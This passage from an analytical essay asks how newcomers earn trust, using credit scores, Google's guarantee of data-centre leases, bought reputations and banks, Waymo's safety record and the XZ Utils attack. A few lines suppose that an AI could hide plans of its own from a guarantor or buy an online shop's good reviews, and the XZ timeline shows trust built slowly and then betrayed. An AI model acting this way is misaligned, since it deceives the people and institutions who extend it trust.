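Easy erasure is equally important. Pei contrasts his result with an earlier one by the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, in which nobody can erase anything. In their model, a patient firm can get nearly the full value of a good reputation just by behaving well, because customers who expect bad quality but keep getting good quality change their minds after a limited number of sales.

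Honest firms in Pei's model never make mistakes, but real ones do. His theorem also requires firms to last a long time compared with how far ahead they plan. If firms become more patient as their lifespans grow, honest ones can do better unless opportunistic ones are common.

Pei cites studies of eBay that are consistent with this pattern. One found that 99.3 percent of reviews were positive even though many customers were dissatisfied, and another found that sellers' reputations usually depended on how many good reviews they had. These findings don't prove that sellers erased bad reviews, since unhappy customers may not have written any.

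### The six-month minimum for a credit score

In American consumer credit, lenders supply the records, so a borrower has less opportunity to erase a default. Companies such as FICO turn the credit bureaus' files into a three-digit score that predicts how likely a person is to repay.

According to FICO's *Introduction to Credit Scoring*, to get a FICO score, a credit file needs at least one account that has been open for six months and at least one that a lender has reported on within the past six months. myFICO's *What are the minimum requirements for a FICO® Score?* explains that a single account can meet both conditions. So a person who opens a first credit card in January can have a score by July.

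That is far less than 72 months, but the two numbers measure different things. In the example at the start of this section, six clean months would raise the lender's confidence from 50 to 56 percent. A lender that wants to be nearly sure would need more, but this may be enough to set a price or offer a small credit limit. Credit can be available early and still be expensive, like the first loan in Diamond's model.

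FICO defends the six-month minimum by arguing that scores based on less information could be unreliable or misleading. Like some consumer advocates, it is also concerned that looser rules would mainly give people poor scores instead of no score, which would not help them get a mortgage. FICO sells the scores, so its defence is not independent evidence that six months is the right length, and another company could choose a shorter minimum.

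The latest official estimate of how many people lack a usable file comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, compared a sample of credit records with census figures for December 2020:

| Credit file in December 2020 | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Record with a score | 87.5% |
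| Record without a score, no recent activity | 5.9% |
| Record without a score, too little information | 3.9% |
| No record | 2.7% |

About one adult in eight had no score, including some 7 million people with no record at all. The bureau's widely quoted earlier estimate, that 11 percent of adults had no record in 2010, was too high because its data left out people whose files contained only deferred student loans, closed accounts or debts in collection. The corrected figure is 5.8 percent.

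More people lacked a score because their records had gone stale than because they had too little information. So a track record can expire, and someone who borrowed responsibly for 20 years and then stopped may have to show recent activity again to get a score. The figures don't measure how long people wait for their first score, or how many people without a score wanted credit and couldn't get it.

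### A history that arrives overnight

Some people skip most of the wait because a relative adds them to a credit card account as an "authorised user", who may spend on the account but has no legal duty to pay the bill. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) explains that the account's whole history normally appears on the authorised user's file, even if the account holder added them recently. Someone with no history can therefore have one that goes back several years once the lender next reports.

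The arrangement exists because of a rule from the 1970s. Married women had complained that they couldn't get credit, because credit bureaus kept the history of joint accounts under their husbands' names. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, therefore required lenders to report accounts for spouses who were authorised users and to consider that history when the spouses applied for credit. Lenders generally reported every authorised user without noting which ones were spouses, so scoring companies could not tell spouses from children or strangers.

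Avery and colleagues at the Federal Reserve studied a national sample of about 300,000 credit records from 2003 and 2004. More than a third of the people whose records contained enough information for a score were authorised users on at least one account. These accounts tended to be older than people's other accounts and to have slightly fewer late payments. The researchers then simulated adding a person to an established account with a good payment history, using a scoring model that Federal Reserve staff had designed to resemble commercial ones. This could raise scores substantially, especially for people with few accounts or short histories.

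The simulation changed only the person's credit file, so it is evidence about how the score responds. Avery and colleagues warn that the higher score may give people more access to credit without making them any more likely to repay. They also mention a study by the rating agency Fitch, which found authorised-user accounts on the files of some high-scoring borrowers who had defaulted on their mortgages.

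Yet when they rebuilt the model without any authorised-user accounts, its predictions became slightly worse. Most people's scores hardly changed, since only 1.3 percent of those with enough information for a score had more authorised-user accounts than accounts of their own. The borrowed histories evidently carried some information about the borrowers. One plausible reason is that account holders usually added people they knew and were willing to let spend their money, so being added worked as a weak version of Norman's introduction in the dress trade.

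That information is lost when the account holder is a paid stranger. In 2007, companies began charging people with poor credit records to be added to somebody else's account, though the buyers never received a card. FICO responded by giving authorised-user accounts less weight in its scores. The simulated gains came from records that predate both changes, so they may overstate the effect of adding someone to an account under FICO's revised model.

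## Borrowing another company's credit: data-centre builders and a purchased bank

A company with no record can ask a company with a better one for a guarantee, which is a promise to pay if the first company does not. A guarantor risks money, whereas Norman risked only his standing when he introduced Diana to the cutter. An AI company, or an AI acting through a company, might use a guarantee to avoid the six years of small loans that the engineer went through.

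Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, are a good test of this idea because they cost billions of dollars and some of the companies that build and rent them are new to the business. In August 2025 Fluidstack, a young company that rents out computing power for AI, agreed to lease three data centres that TeraWulf had yet to build at its Lake Mariner site in New York State. Until then, TeraWulf had earned most of its money by mining bitcoin, which means running computers that process the digital currency's transactions in return for new coins.

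Fluidstack would pay TeraWulf about $6.7 billion in rent over ten years, or about $16 billion if it extended the leases, according to *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025), a notice from Fluidstack's lawyers, Cooley. TeraWulf needed to borrow to pay for construction, and its lenders would depend on Fluidstack to keep paying rent. Google agreed to guarantee $3.2 billion of that rent.

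### Who owed what to whom

| Party | What it promised | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Fluidstack | Ten years' rent on each building, starting when the building is ready | Space and power for its customers' computers |
| TeraWulf | To finish the buildings, adding its own money if necessary | The rent, and loans to build with |
| Google | To stand behind $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's rent | The right to buy 73.5 million TeraWulf shares for a cent each |
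| Lenders | $3.2 billion | 7.75 percent interest, and a claim on the buildings and other property |

TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025), a report to investors, includes the agreement with Google. If Fluidstack stops paying or becomes insolvent, TeraWulf must tell Google, which has 30 days to check the facts. Google can then pay a termination fee and let the lease end, or pay the overdue rent and take over the lease. In the first six years, it must take over the lease unless the equipment in the building would use less than half of the planned power, in which case it can still choose the fee. If Fluidstack has missed payments but is not insolvent, Google can also delay the choice by paying the missing rent, while TeraWulf pursues Fluidstack for the money.

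A guarantee like this doesn't remove the need to judge the newcomer, but it changes who has to do it. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a tenant defaults on $3.2 billion of rent, and a 1 percent chance that the guarantor then fails to pay. The lender's risk falls from 20 percent to 0.2 percent, so it hardly needs to know the tenant. The guarantor, however, now expects to pay out $640 million on average. If it can recover 70 percent of that by using the building, its expected loss is $192 million. It should agree only if its fee is worth more than

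*d* × (1 − *v*) × *G*,

where *d* is the chance of default, *v* the share it can recover and *G* the amount it guarantees. So a guarantor makes sense if it knows the newcomer better than the lender does, or would lose less from a default. Google runs data centres already, and could use the buildings more easily than a bank could. If it paid the termination fee instead, it would get a share of the TeraWulf subsidiary that is developing the site, equal to the fee divided by the cost of the development.

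### What Google charged

Google took its fee in warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. For guaranteeing $1.8 billion of rent on the first two buildings, it received the right to buy 41.0 million TeraWulf shares at one cent each, or about $410,000 in total. On TeraWulf's *WULF Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), managers put this at about 8 percent of the company. Five days after the first leases, Fluidstack leased the third building. TeraWulf (2025) announced that Google would add $1.4 billion to its guarantee and receive warrants for another 32.5 million shares, raising its stake to 14 percent. Both times, Google received warrants for about 23 million shares per $1 billion guaranteed.

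Fluidstack needed the guarantee, but TeraWulf's shareholders paid for it by giving up part of their company. They may have recovered some of the cost through higher rent.

The fee turned out to be large. TeraWulf (2026) valued its warrant liabilities at $845 million at the end of 2025 and $1.82 billion at the end of June 2026. Most of this seems to belong to Google, since 73.5 million shares would be worth about $1.8 billion at the July price of about $25 reported in International Business Times' *TeraWulf Stock Soars Nearly 18%*. On that estimate, Google's fee had grown to more than half of the sum it had guaranteed. But the warrants lost value in the following quarter, and they would have been worth little if the project had failed.

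### A $3.2 billion loan in nine weeks

TeraWulf signed the first leases on 13 August 2025. On 16 October, 64 days later, it announced the terms on which it would borrow $3.2 billion by selling notes, a form of tradeable loan (TeraWulf, 2025). Investors placed orders for more than $10 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025). The engineer waited six years for less than a hundredth of that sum. The 64 days exclude any negotiations before the leases, but even several months of talks would be short compared with six years.

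The lenders treated the notes as riskier than a loan to Google itself. Moody's and Fitch, two agencies that grade debt, rated them Ba2 and BB, near the top of the "junk" range. The debt of Google's parent company, Alphabet, has some of the highest ratings agencies give.

One reason for the difference is that Google's promise had not yet taken effect. TeraWulf's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), warned investors that the guarantee on each building starts only when the lease does. If construction runs so late that Fluidstack cancels, Google owes nothing. It also owes nothing if a lease ends for a reason other than missed payments or insolvency. A dispute over whether Google owes money could also delay payment.

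During construction, the lenders therefore had to rely on TeraWulf, which was new to building on this scale. They took collateral, including almost all the assets of the subsidiary that borrowed the money. TeraWulf promised to supply whatever money the subsidiary needed to finish on time, and Google pledged its warrants to the lenders until the work was complete.

TeraWulf and Fluidstack used the same arrangement again in October, for a joint project at Abernathy in Texas. Fluidstack committed to 25 years of payments worth $9.5 billion, and Google guaranteed $1.3 billion of them, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership With Fluidstack*. In December TeraWulf (2025) announced that the project would borrow $1.3 billion at 7.25 percent. At both sites, Google guaranteed as much as the project borrowed by selling notes, but less than half the rent TeraWulf hoped to collect.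 The guarantees were apparently meant to reassure lenders rather than protect all of TeraWulf's expected income.

In this case at least, construction took much longer than borrowing and held the project up longer than a lack of trust did. TeraWulf finished handing over the first of Fluidstack's buildings in early July 2026, nearly 11 months after the lease, and the first $600 million of Google's guarantee took effect only then. TeraWulf (2026) reported that the other two buildings were still under construction at the end of September. It had originally expected the third to start operating in the second half of 2026, but now expected to begin delivering it in early 2027.

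### What Fluidstack's own record can show

Fluidstack made new deals before earlier ones had ended. Its agreement with TeraWulf in Texas was the sixth Fluidstack deal on which the law firm Cooley had advised in 2025, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Joint Venture With TeraWulf* (2025). No rent was due yet at Lake Mariner, so nobody could know whether Fluidstack would pay it.

In July 2026 a group led by Fluidstack agreed to buy TeraWulf's half of the Texas project for about $530 million. TeraWulf completed the sale within the next quarter but agreed to take more than half of the money later. Fluidstack had evidently found partners willing to invest with it less than a year after its first TeraWulf lease, but that is weak evidence that it will pay rent for a decade. The ten-year leases will not end until 2036 or later, and Google's guarantee does not shorten the wait to find out.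 It lets the parties build before they know the outcome, because they have agreed in advance who will bear the loss.

### Why Google agreed, and what it can refuse

Google had reasons to want the data centres built. insider.gr's *Deal 19 δισ. δολαρίων με Anthropic για TeraWulf* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had hired Fluidstack to build data centres in New York and Texas under a $50 billion plan. ServerNews' *Google выступит поручителем по кредиту TeraWulf при строительстве ЦОД для Anthropic* reports that Anthropic had also announced it would buy a million of Google's AI chips. Google was therefore probably helping a customer for its own technology, and it could judge that customer's demand better than an ordinary lender.

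A newcomer whose plans don't benefit a rich company would find it harder to get such help. Even some newcomers with a well-known customer must search for it. ServerNews reported in late 2026 that Nscale, another cloud company building for Anthropic, was still trying to arrange a large guarantor, possibly the chipmaker Nvidia.

A guarantor also gains power over the company it helps. Google had agreed to the first two leases but was free to refuse to support the Texas project. No party to the Lake Mariner agreement can transfer it to another company without the others' consent, which they can't unreasonably withhold. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can replace it as tenant. Google might also keep Fluidstack's customers, since it must offer the largest ones up to a year of continued access.

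An AI that does what a trusted company wants can use that company's credit from its first day. An AI with plans of its own would have to hide them from the guarantor or persuade it to accept them. The guarantor has more reason than anyone else to investigate, because it will have to pay if things go wrong.

### Buying a good name

A newcomer with money can also buy a reputation, as people with poor credit did when they paid to join a stranger's credit card account. In *What's in a Name?* (1999), the economist Steven Tadelis modelled firms whose only asset is a name and its track record. Customers can see the record but not whether the name has a new owner. Tadelis showed that firms will then trade names, because a new firm that buys a good name can charge more from its first day.

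Tadelis found that good firms cannot shut bad firms out of the market for the best names by outbidding them. If only good firms bought good names, customers would pay so much to deal with their owners that bad firms would want to buy them too. A good firm has an advantage in being more likely to keep a purchased record clean, but it also has less need to buy one because it could more easily build its own.

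For example, suppose each firm does two jobs. Customers pay $60 for a job under a new name and $80 for one under a name with a good record. Good firms succeed 90 percent of the time and bad firms 50 percent, and any firm that fails starts again under a new name. A firm that buys a good name earns $20 more on its first job than one that starts under a new name. For the second job, a firm of either kind gets $80 if its first job succeeded and $60 if it failed, whether or not it bought a name. A good name is therefore worth $20 to either kind of firm, and the good firm has no reason to bid more for it than the bad firm.

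Small changes in what customers will pay under an old name can determine whether a good or a bad firm buys it. If another success raised the price under the name to $90, the name would be worth $9 more to a good firm but only $5 more to a bad one, so the good firm would win the auction and probably keep the name good. But if customers forgave one failure and still paid $75, the name would be worth $1.50 more to a good firm and $7.50 more to a bad one, because the bad firm is more likely to need forgiveness. The bad firm would then win the auction and probably damage the name.

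George Mailath and Larry Samuelson reached a related conclusion in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2001). In their model, competent firms are most likely to buy average reputations and try to improve them, while inept firms find it profitable to buy very good ones and use them up.

Tadelis's result depends on customers not noticing the sale. An AI might exploit this by buying an online shop with years of good reviews, if the site let the shop keep them. It would find it much harder to buy a business whose owners the authorities check.

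### Two ways to become a bank

To operate as a national bank in the United States, a company needs a charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which examines the applicant's owners, managers and plans. Varo, which offers financial services through a phone app, applied for a new charter in 2017. The OCC gave it preliminary approval in August 2018 and a full charter on 31 July 2020. Varo's chief executive said the process had cost nearly $100 million.

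LendingClub, an online lender, bought a bank instead. It announced on 18 February 2020 that it would pay $185 million for Radius, a Boston bank founded in the 1980s, and completed the purchase on 1 February 2021. Getting a bank this way took just under a year, compared with about three for Varo.

The costs are harder to compare because Varo spent its $100 million on becoming a bank, while LendingClub's $185 million also bought a working business with customers, staff and loans. LendingClub was also better known to regulators and investors, having arranged loans since 2007, so some of its speed may have come from its own record. Two companies are too few to show how much time a purchase usually saves.

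Buying the bank did not give LendingClub the regulators' trust either. The OCC and the Federal Reserve had to approve the deal, and for at least three years afterwards the OCC required LendingClub's bank to hold capital worth 11 percent of its assets. An ordinary American bank needs only 5 percent to count as well capitalised on that measure. Capital absorbs losses before depositors are at risk, so the OCC was making the new owner put more of its own money at risk until it had a record of running a bank.

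Varo and LendingClub each did business under a partner bank's charter until it had its own. The Bancorp Bank held the deposits of Varo's customers, and WebBank issued the loans that LendingClub arranged. The partners charged for this and could have ended the arrangement, but it let customers open accounts and borrow money years before Varo or LendingClub became a bank.

### Customers who did not wait

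Guarantees and purchases are useful only if the other side insists on a record, and many customers don't. Anthropic was founded only in 2021, yet by its own figures its annualised revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026, doubling roughly every three months. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

This is evidence against premise 2, that people go by a track record, at least for purchases customers can test and reverse. A software company can try Claude on its own code in an afternoon, start with one team and cancel if the results are poor. Anthropic also replaced its models several times during this period. Customers who moved to each new model cannot have waited for years of evidence about it, although they may have relied on experience with earlier ones.

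Anthropic had help from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have much longer records and sell access to Claude through their cloud services. A bank that already keeps its data with Amazon can add Claude to the same account, under security rules and payment terms that its lawyers have already examined, so it doesn't have to start by investigating an unfamiliar supplier. It still has to decide whether to rely on Claude's answers, because the cloud company does not promise that they are right. Anthropic's total revenue does not show how many customers would have bought as quickly without this help.

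Revenue is also an imperfect measure of trust. A company might spend $1 million on Claude and have an engineer check every line of code Claude writes. Another might spend $10,000 and let Claude pay invoices without asking anyone. The second company trusts Claude more, because it lets Claude's actions determine more of its gains or losses. Revenue can grow without customers giving a product more authority, because the product has improved, existing customers use it more, or they fear falling behind competitors.

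Lenders considering a long commitment to Anthropic still wanted more assurance than its fast-growing sales gave them. In July 2026 Anthropic signed a 20-year lease, worth about $19 billion, for a data centre that TeraWulf is building in Kentucky. TeraWulf planned to raise debt for the site, and on 4 November it announced that Google would provide credit support for that debt. TeraWulf's chief executive, Paul Prager, said the company had structured its Anthropic leases "from the outset to address counterparty credit", meaning the risk that the tenant might not pay. CNA's *TeraWulf gets credit backstop from Google for Anthropic data-center project* described the agreement as the latest of several in which big technology companies have backed smaller AI firms.

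Anthropic's customers can leave next month if Claude disappoints them, but whoever finances the Kentucky site has to consider whether Anthropic will still be paying rent in the 2040s, and its 2026 sales are only limited evidence of that. ServerNews instead attributed the need for a guarantee to TeraWulf's modest size. Both explanations may be right, since the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings and on Anthropic to pay the rent.

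## Robotaxis: one record built by many vehicles at once

A newcomer without a guarantor like Google has to build its own record. An AI might do this faster than a person could, because many copies of it can work at once and pool their results. Robotaxis, or taxis without a human driver, are a good test of this. The cars in a fleet run much the same software, so each mile one car drives is evidence about the rest.

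### How many miles without a death?

Suppose a car has a probability *R* of a fatal crash on each mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *R*)ⁿ. If this chance is only 5 percent and the car gets through the *n* miles anyway, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its true rate is below *R*. Solving (1 − *R*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *R*) ≈ 3/*R*,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *R*) is close to −*R* when *R* is small. For example, it takes about 300 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100.

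*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation paper by Kalra and Paddock, applied this method to self-driving cars. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no more dangerous than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and 2,500 cars would take six months.

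More generally, the time needed is

*T* = 3/(*R* × *N* × *v*) + *L*,

where *N* is the number of vehicles, *v* is the number of miles each drives in a year, and *L* is the outcome lag. Adding vehicles shortens the driving but not the lag. With crashes the lag is short, since people usually know within days whether anyone was badly hurt, though it can take months to collect and publish the reports.

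The 275 million miles are a minimum, because even a safe fleet will have some fatal crashes. If its true rate were half the human one, it would have only a 22 percent chance of driving that far without a death. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that it is better than human drivers by a given fraction, *A*. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, it needs about

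6.2 × (1 − *A*) ÷ (*A*² × *H*)

miles, where *H* is the human rate. For a fleet with 20 percent fewer deaths, this comes to 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the 100 cars. Injuries are some 70 times more common than deaths, so the same test for injuries takes 161 million miles.

Kalra (2017) told Congress in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits* that a road test doesn't prove that someone will drive safely, but the authorities license people who pass it. One plausible reason is that they know from experience how those people usually drive. They had no such experience with driverless cars.

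### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has the largest record. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023, and a small service in Austin in 2024.

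Waymo (2023) reported on its first million driverless miles in February 2023. IIHS puts the distance driven from 2021 to 2024 at about 50 million miles, and Chowdhry's *Waymo* (2026) gives the total at the end of 2025. Waymo's safety page has the latest figure.

| Date | Total driverless miles |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | 1 million |
| End of 2024 | About 50 million |
| End of 2025 | 170.7 million |
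| End of June 2026 | 271.3 million |

Waymo now drives about 50 million miles every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). That is about as far as it drove in the four years to the end of 2024.

The total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's figure assumes no deaths. Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) recounts that in January 2025 a human driver caused a pile-up in San Francisco that killed a man and hit an empty Waymo. A motorcyclist in Arizona also died in 2025 after hitting a Waymo. Neither Waymo appears to have been at fault, but the national death rate includes all deaths regardless of fault.

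After one failure, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7, and after two it becomes 6.3, which raises the target to about 580 million miles. With no further deaths, Waymo would reach that target around the end of 2027. In August 2026, a pedestrian died in a Dallas crash involving a Waymo. A third death adds about 130 million miles to the target, or eight months of driving at the current pace.

This way of counting puts Waymo at a disadvantage, because a five-car pile-up that kills one person would count against all five cars but add only one death to the national rate. Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare fatal crashes.

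### Fewer injuries than human drivers

For less severe crashes, Waymo compares those it has to report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whoever was at fault, with police records from the counties where it operates. The figures for human drivers include only passenger vehicles and leave out motorways. Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

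| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals are approximate and follow from Waymo's crash counts if we treat the human rates as exact. The interval for serious injuries is wide because Waymo had only about three such crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 58.

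The adjustment for unreported injuries matters less than it might seem. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

Another possible distortion is that many of the cars are empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. A car driven by a human always has someone inside who could get hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags open whether or not the car is occupied. Since airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did, empty cars probably don't explain most of the difference.

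IIHS made its own comparison, using crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police. It found 64 such crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, 68 percent fewer than human drivers would have had. The reduction for injury crashes was 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

The results for single cities were less consistent. IIHS found that Waymo's rate was 76 percent below the human one in Phoenix, 35 percent below it in San Francisco, and 4 percent above it in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes. The gap doesn't show that either is wrong, because the studies cover different years and kinds of crash and estimate the human rate differently, and such choices can change the result for one city a lot.

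IIHS also criticised the data, because companies must report crashes but not how far they have driven. Waymo is the only one that volunteers its driverless mileage, so IIHS could count other companies' crashes but not calculate their crash rates.

*L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Matthew Raifman, who studies self-driving cars at the University of California, Berkeley. He thinks the cars are probably much safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only "within the context of where the AVs are allowed to operate today", which mostly means cities with mild weather. The article also reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of that fall may come from a rule change, since companies had to report even trivial scrapes until 2025.

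### Permission came before the statistics

Waymo could collect statistical proof of safety only because regulators let it operate before that proof existed. Its Phoenix service opened to the public more than two years before Waymo reported its first million driverless miles. Waymo was already carrying passengers in Atlanta when it published figures in September 2025, but it had driven too little there to compare itself with the city's human drivers (Waymo, 2025). Atlanta first appeared in the comparison in the update covering miles up to March 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026).

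Waymo also tests each new version of its software before release, and it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent of them when it replaced the other driver. Simulation produces evidence much faster than driving does, but anyone who relies on that evidence has to trust the simulator.

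Regulatory approval also took time. In December 2022, Waymo and General Motors' Cruise applied to charge for driverless rides at any hour across San Francisco. The California Public Utilities Commission approved the applications in August 2023, about eight months later. Putting more cars on the road would not have made the commissioners vote sooner. If a regulator starts its review only once the evidence is complete, the review adds to *T*, and its share of *T* increases as fleets grow.

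Waymo's history therefore contains three kinds of delay. From 2009 to 2020, Waymo was mostly making the cars work, which depended on ability rather than trust. Reviews like California's then took months. Gathering the statistics has taken years, but Waymo was running a business meanwhile, so this did not hold it up the way repaying small loans held up the engineer.

Regulators have a good reason to widen permission in steps, because a large fleet gathers evidence faster but also does more harm before anyone can react. If 100,000 cars drove as much as RAND assumed, they would cover 275 million miles in five days. If it then took a month to collect the crash reports, the fleet would drive another 1.8 billion miles in the meantime, and if the cars were twice as dangerous as human drivers, they would kill about 40 people. A hundred equally dangerous cars would probably kill nobody in a month.

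Kalra recommended steps of this kind in 2017. Federal law let a manufacturer sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year that did not meet the usual safety standards, if it could show they were as safe as vehicles that did. Developers wanted to raise the limit to 100,000. She suggested raising it only after the first vehicles had proved safe on the road.

Waymo still enters each new market in stages. It first has human drivers map the streets, then tests the cars with specialists, and only later offers rides. It plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028.

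Some local objections to robotaxis aren't about crashes, so a good record elsewhere doesn't settle them, and driving more miles wouldn't either. San Diego's council voted in September 2026 to ask California for power over when and how robotaxis operate in the city. One member complained that the council had not even known when the cars were coming. Culver City passed rules on where robotaxis may charge, park and be cleaned.

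### Failures that hit every car at once

The formula for *T* assumes that each mile is a separate trial. This is roughly true of ordinary collisions, since a crash in Phoenix doesn't make one in Austin more likely. But all the cars might fail together in an ice storm, a cyberattack or a power cut that turns off the traffic lights.

Failures that hit many cars at once are measured over time rather than miles, so adding cars doesn't produce evidence any faster. To show with 95 percent confidence that such failures happen less than once in ten years, a fleet needs 30 years without one, whether it has 100 cars or 100,000. Spreading the fleet over several cities helps with storms and power cuts, which strike different places at different times, but not with a cyberattack on the software that all the cars share.

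Human drivers make more mistakes than robotaxis, but they rarely all make the same one on the same day. Pooling the record of a whole fleet therefore works best for showing how often single cars fail, and gives little evidence about the rarer event of thousands failing together.

### Which old miles still count?

Waymo keeps changing its software and pools the miles driven by all versions. It argues that separating the miles by version would make each comparison statistically weaker, and that most of the miles are recent. About four-fifths were driven in 2025 or later.

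Suppose a sceptic counted only the miles driven by the current software version, and Waymo replaced that version every three months. Each version would drive about 50 million miles. Even with no deaths, this could only rule out a rate above 3 ÷ 50 million, or 6 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the rate in RAND's calculation. Fifty million miles would be enough to show that each version rarely injures anyone, but a company that updates its software this often can't show from driving alone that each version rarely causes deaths.

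Pooling miles from different software versions is reasonable if each version is at least as good as the last. Waymo tests for that before release, so outsiders who count the older versions' miles as evidence about the current one are partly trusting Waymo's tests. The same condition applies when the vehicle changes. Waymo is now introducing a new taxi, the Ojai, that is better equipped for snow, but the cities in Waymo's crash comparison get hardly any snow.

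### How Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023, less than two months after the commission's vote, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide within days, and in December 2024 General Motors said it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

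Under the 3/*R* rule, a single failure only means that the fleet has to drive further, but the regulator had reason to treat the Cruise crash as more serious. When a human taxi driver drags a pedestrian, we learn little about other taxi drivers. But any Cruise car with the same software might have pulled over in the same situation, so one crash revealed a fault in the whole fleet. Copies that pool their driving can build a record quickly, but they can all lose it after a single failure.

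The department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its technology, and said that Cruise had at first not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this. The accusation mattered beyond the one crash because a regulator that relies on a company's own reports has to ask what else might be missing, as customers do in Pei's model of sellers who erase their failures. Waymo kept its permits, so the damage to Cruise's record did not close the market to other robotaxis.

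### Which deals resemble driving?

Copies can build a record quickly when each trial is short, its result soon becomes clear and one failure does limited harm. The 3/*R* rule shows how much this matters. In the examples below, an AI has as many copies as it needs and none of them fails:

| Work | Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed | Outcome lag | Least time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying invoices, with a quarterly audit | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 months | About 3 months |
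| Repaying one-year loans | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 year | 1 year |
| Paying rent on ten-year leases | 1 in 10 | 30 | 10 years | 10 years |

A hundred copies of an AI that each paid 300 invoices a day would pay 30,000 in one day, but would then wait three months for auditors to check them. Answering customers' questions and fixing small software faults are more like driving a robotaxi, because someone usually notices a bad answer or a broken program quickly.

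Extra copies of an AI could hold all 30 ten-year leases at once, which would take ten years instead of 300, but they couldn't shorten the time further. The landlords would also have to accept 30 unproven tenants that share the same weaknesses and might all stop paying in the same recession. Running a new power station or managing a pension fund is more like leasing than driving, because the most expensive mistakes may take decades to appear.

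## Newcomers to open-source software, human and AI

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out whole tasks, already fix small bugs for strangers in open-source projects. These projects publish their code and let anyone propose changes. Volunteers maintain most of this software, although much of the internet depends on it.

A newcomer begins with a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. Automatic tests may check whether the change breaks anything. Then a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, reads it and decides whether to merge it into the code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) notes, citing earlier research, that maintainers also consider the contributor's reputation, past dealings with the project and how readily they respond during the review. A contributor whose proposals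 keep passing may eventually get the right to approve changes and publish new versions. Each project decides how long that takes.

Merging a proposal takes fairly little trust, because the maintainer can read the code first. Giving someone the right to approve changes takes much more, since the maintainer will no longer check everything that person does.

### Jia Tan's 28 months at XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a widely used set of file compression tools. Lasse Collin, who had helped design its file format in the 2000s, was maintaining it as an unpaid hobby when someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him improvements. The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed what happened next in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

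| Date | Step | Time since first proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Jia Tan proposes a first, harmless change | – |
| 7 February 2022 | Collin merges a change by Jia Tan for the first time | 3 months |
| 29 June 2022 | Collin calls Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already" | 8 months |
| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan merges changes directly | 14 months |
| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a new version for the first time | 17 months |
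| 23 February 2024 | Jia Tan adds hidden malicious code | 28 months |
| 28 March 2024 | Andres Freund, a developer outside the project, discovers the attack | 29 months |

By the time Freund found it, the malicious code had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two editions of the Linux operating system.

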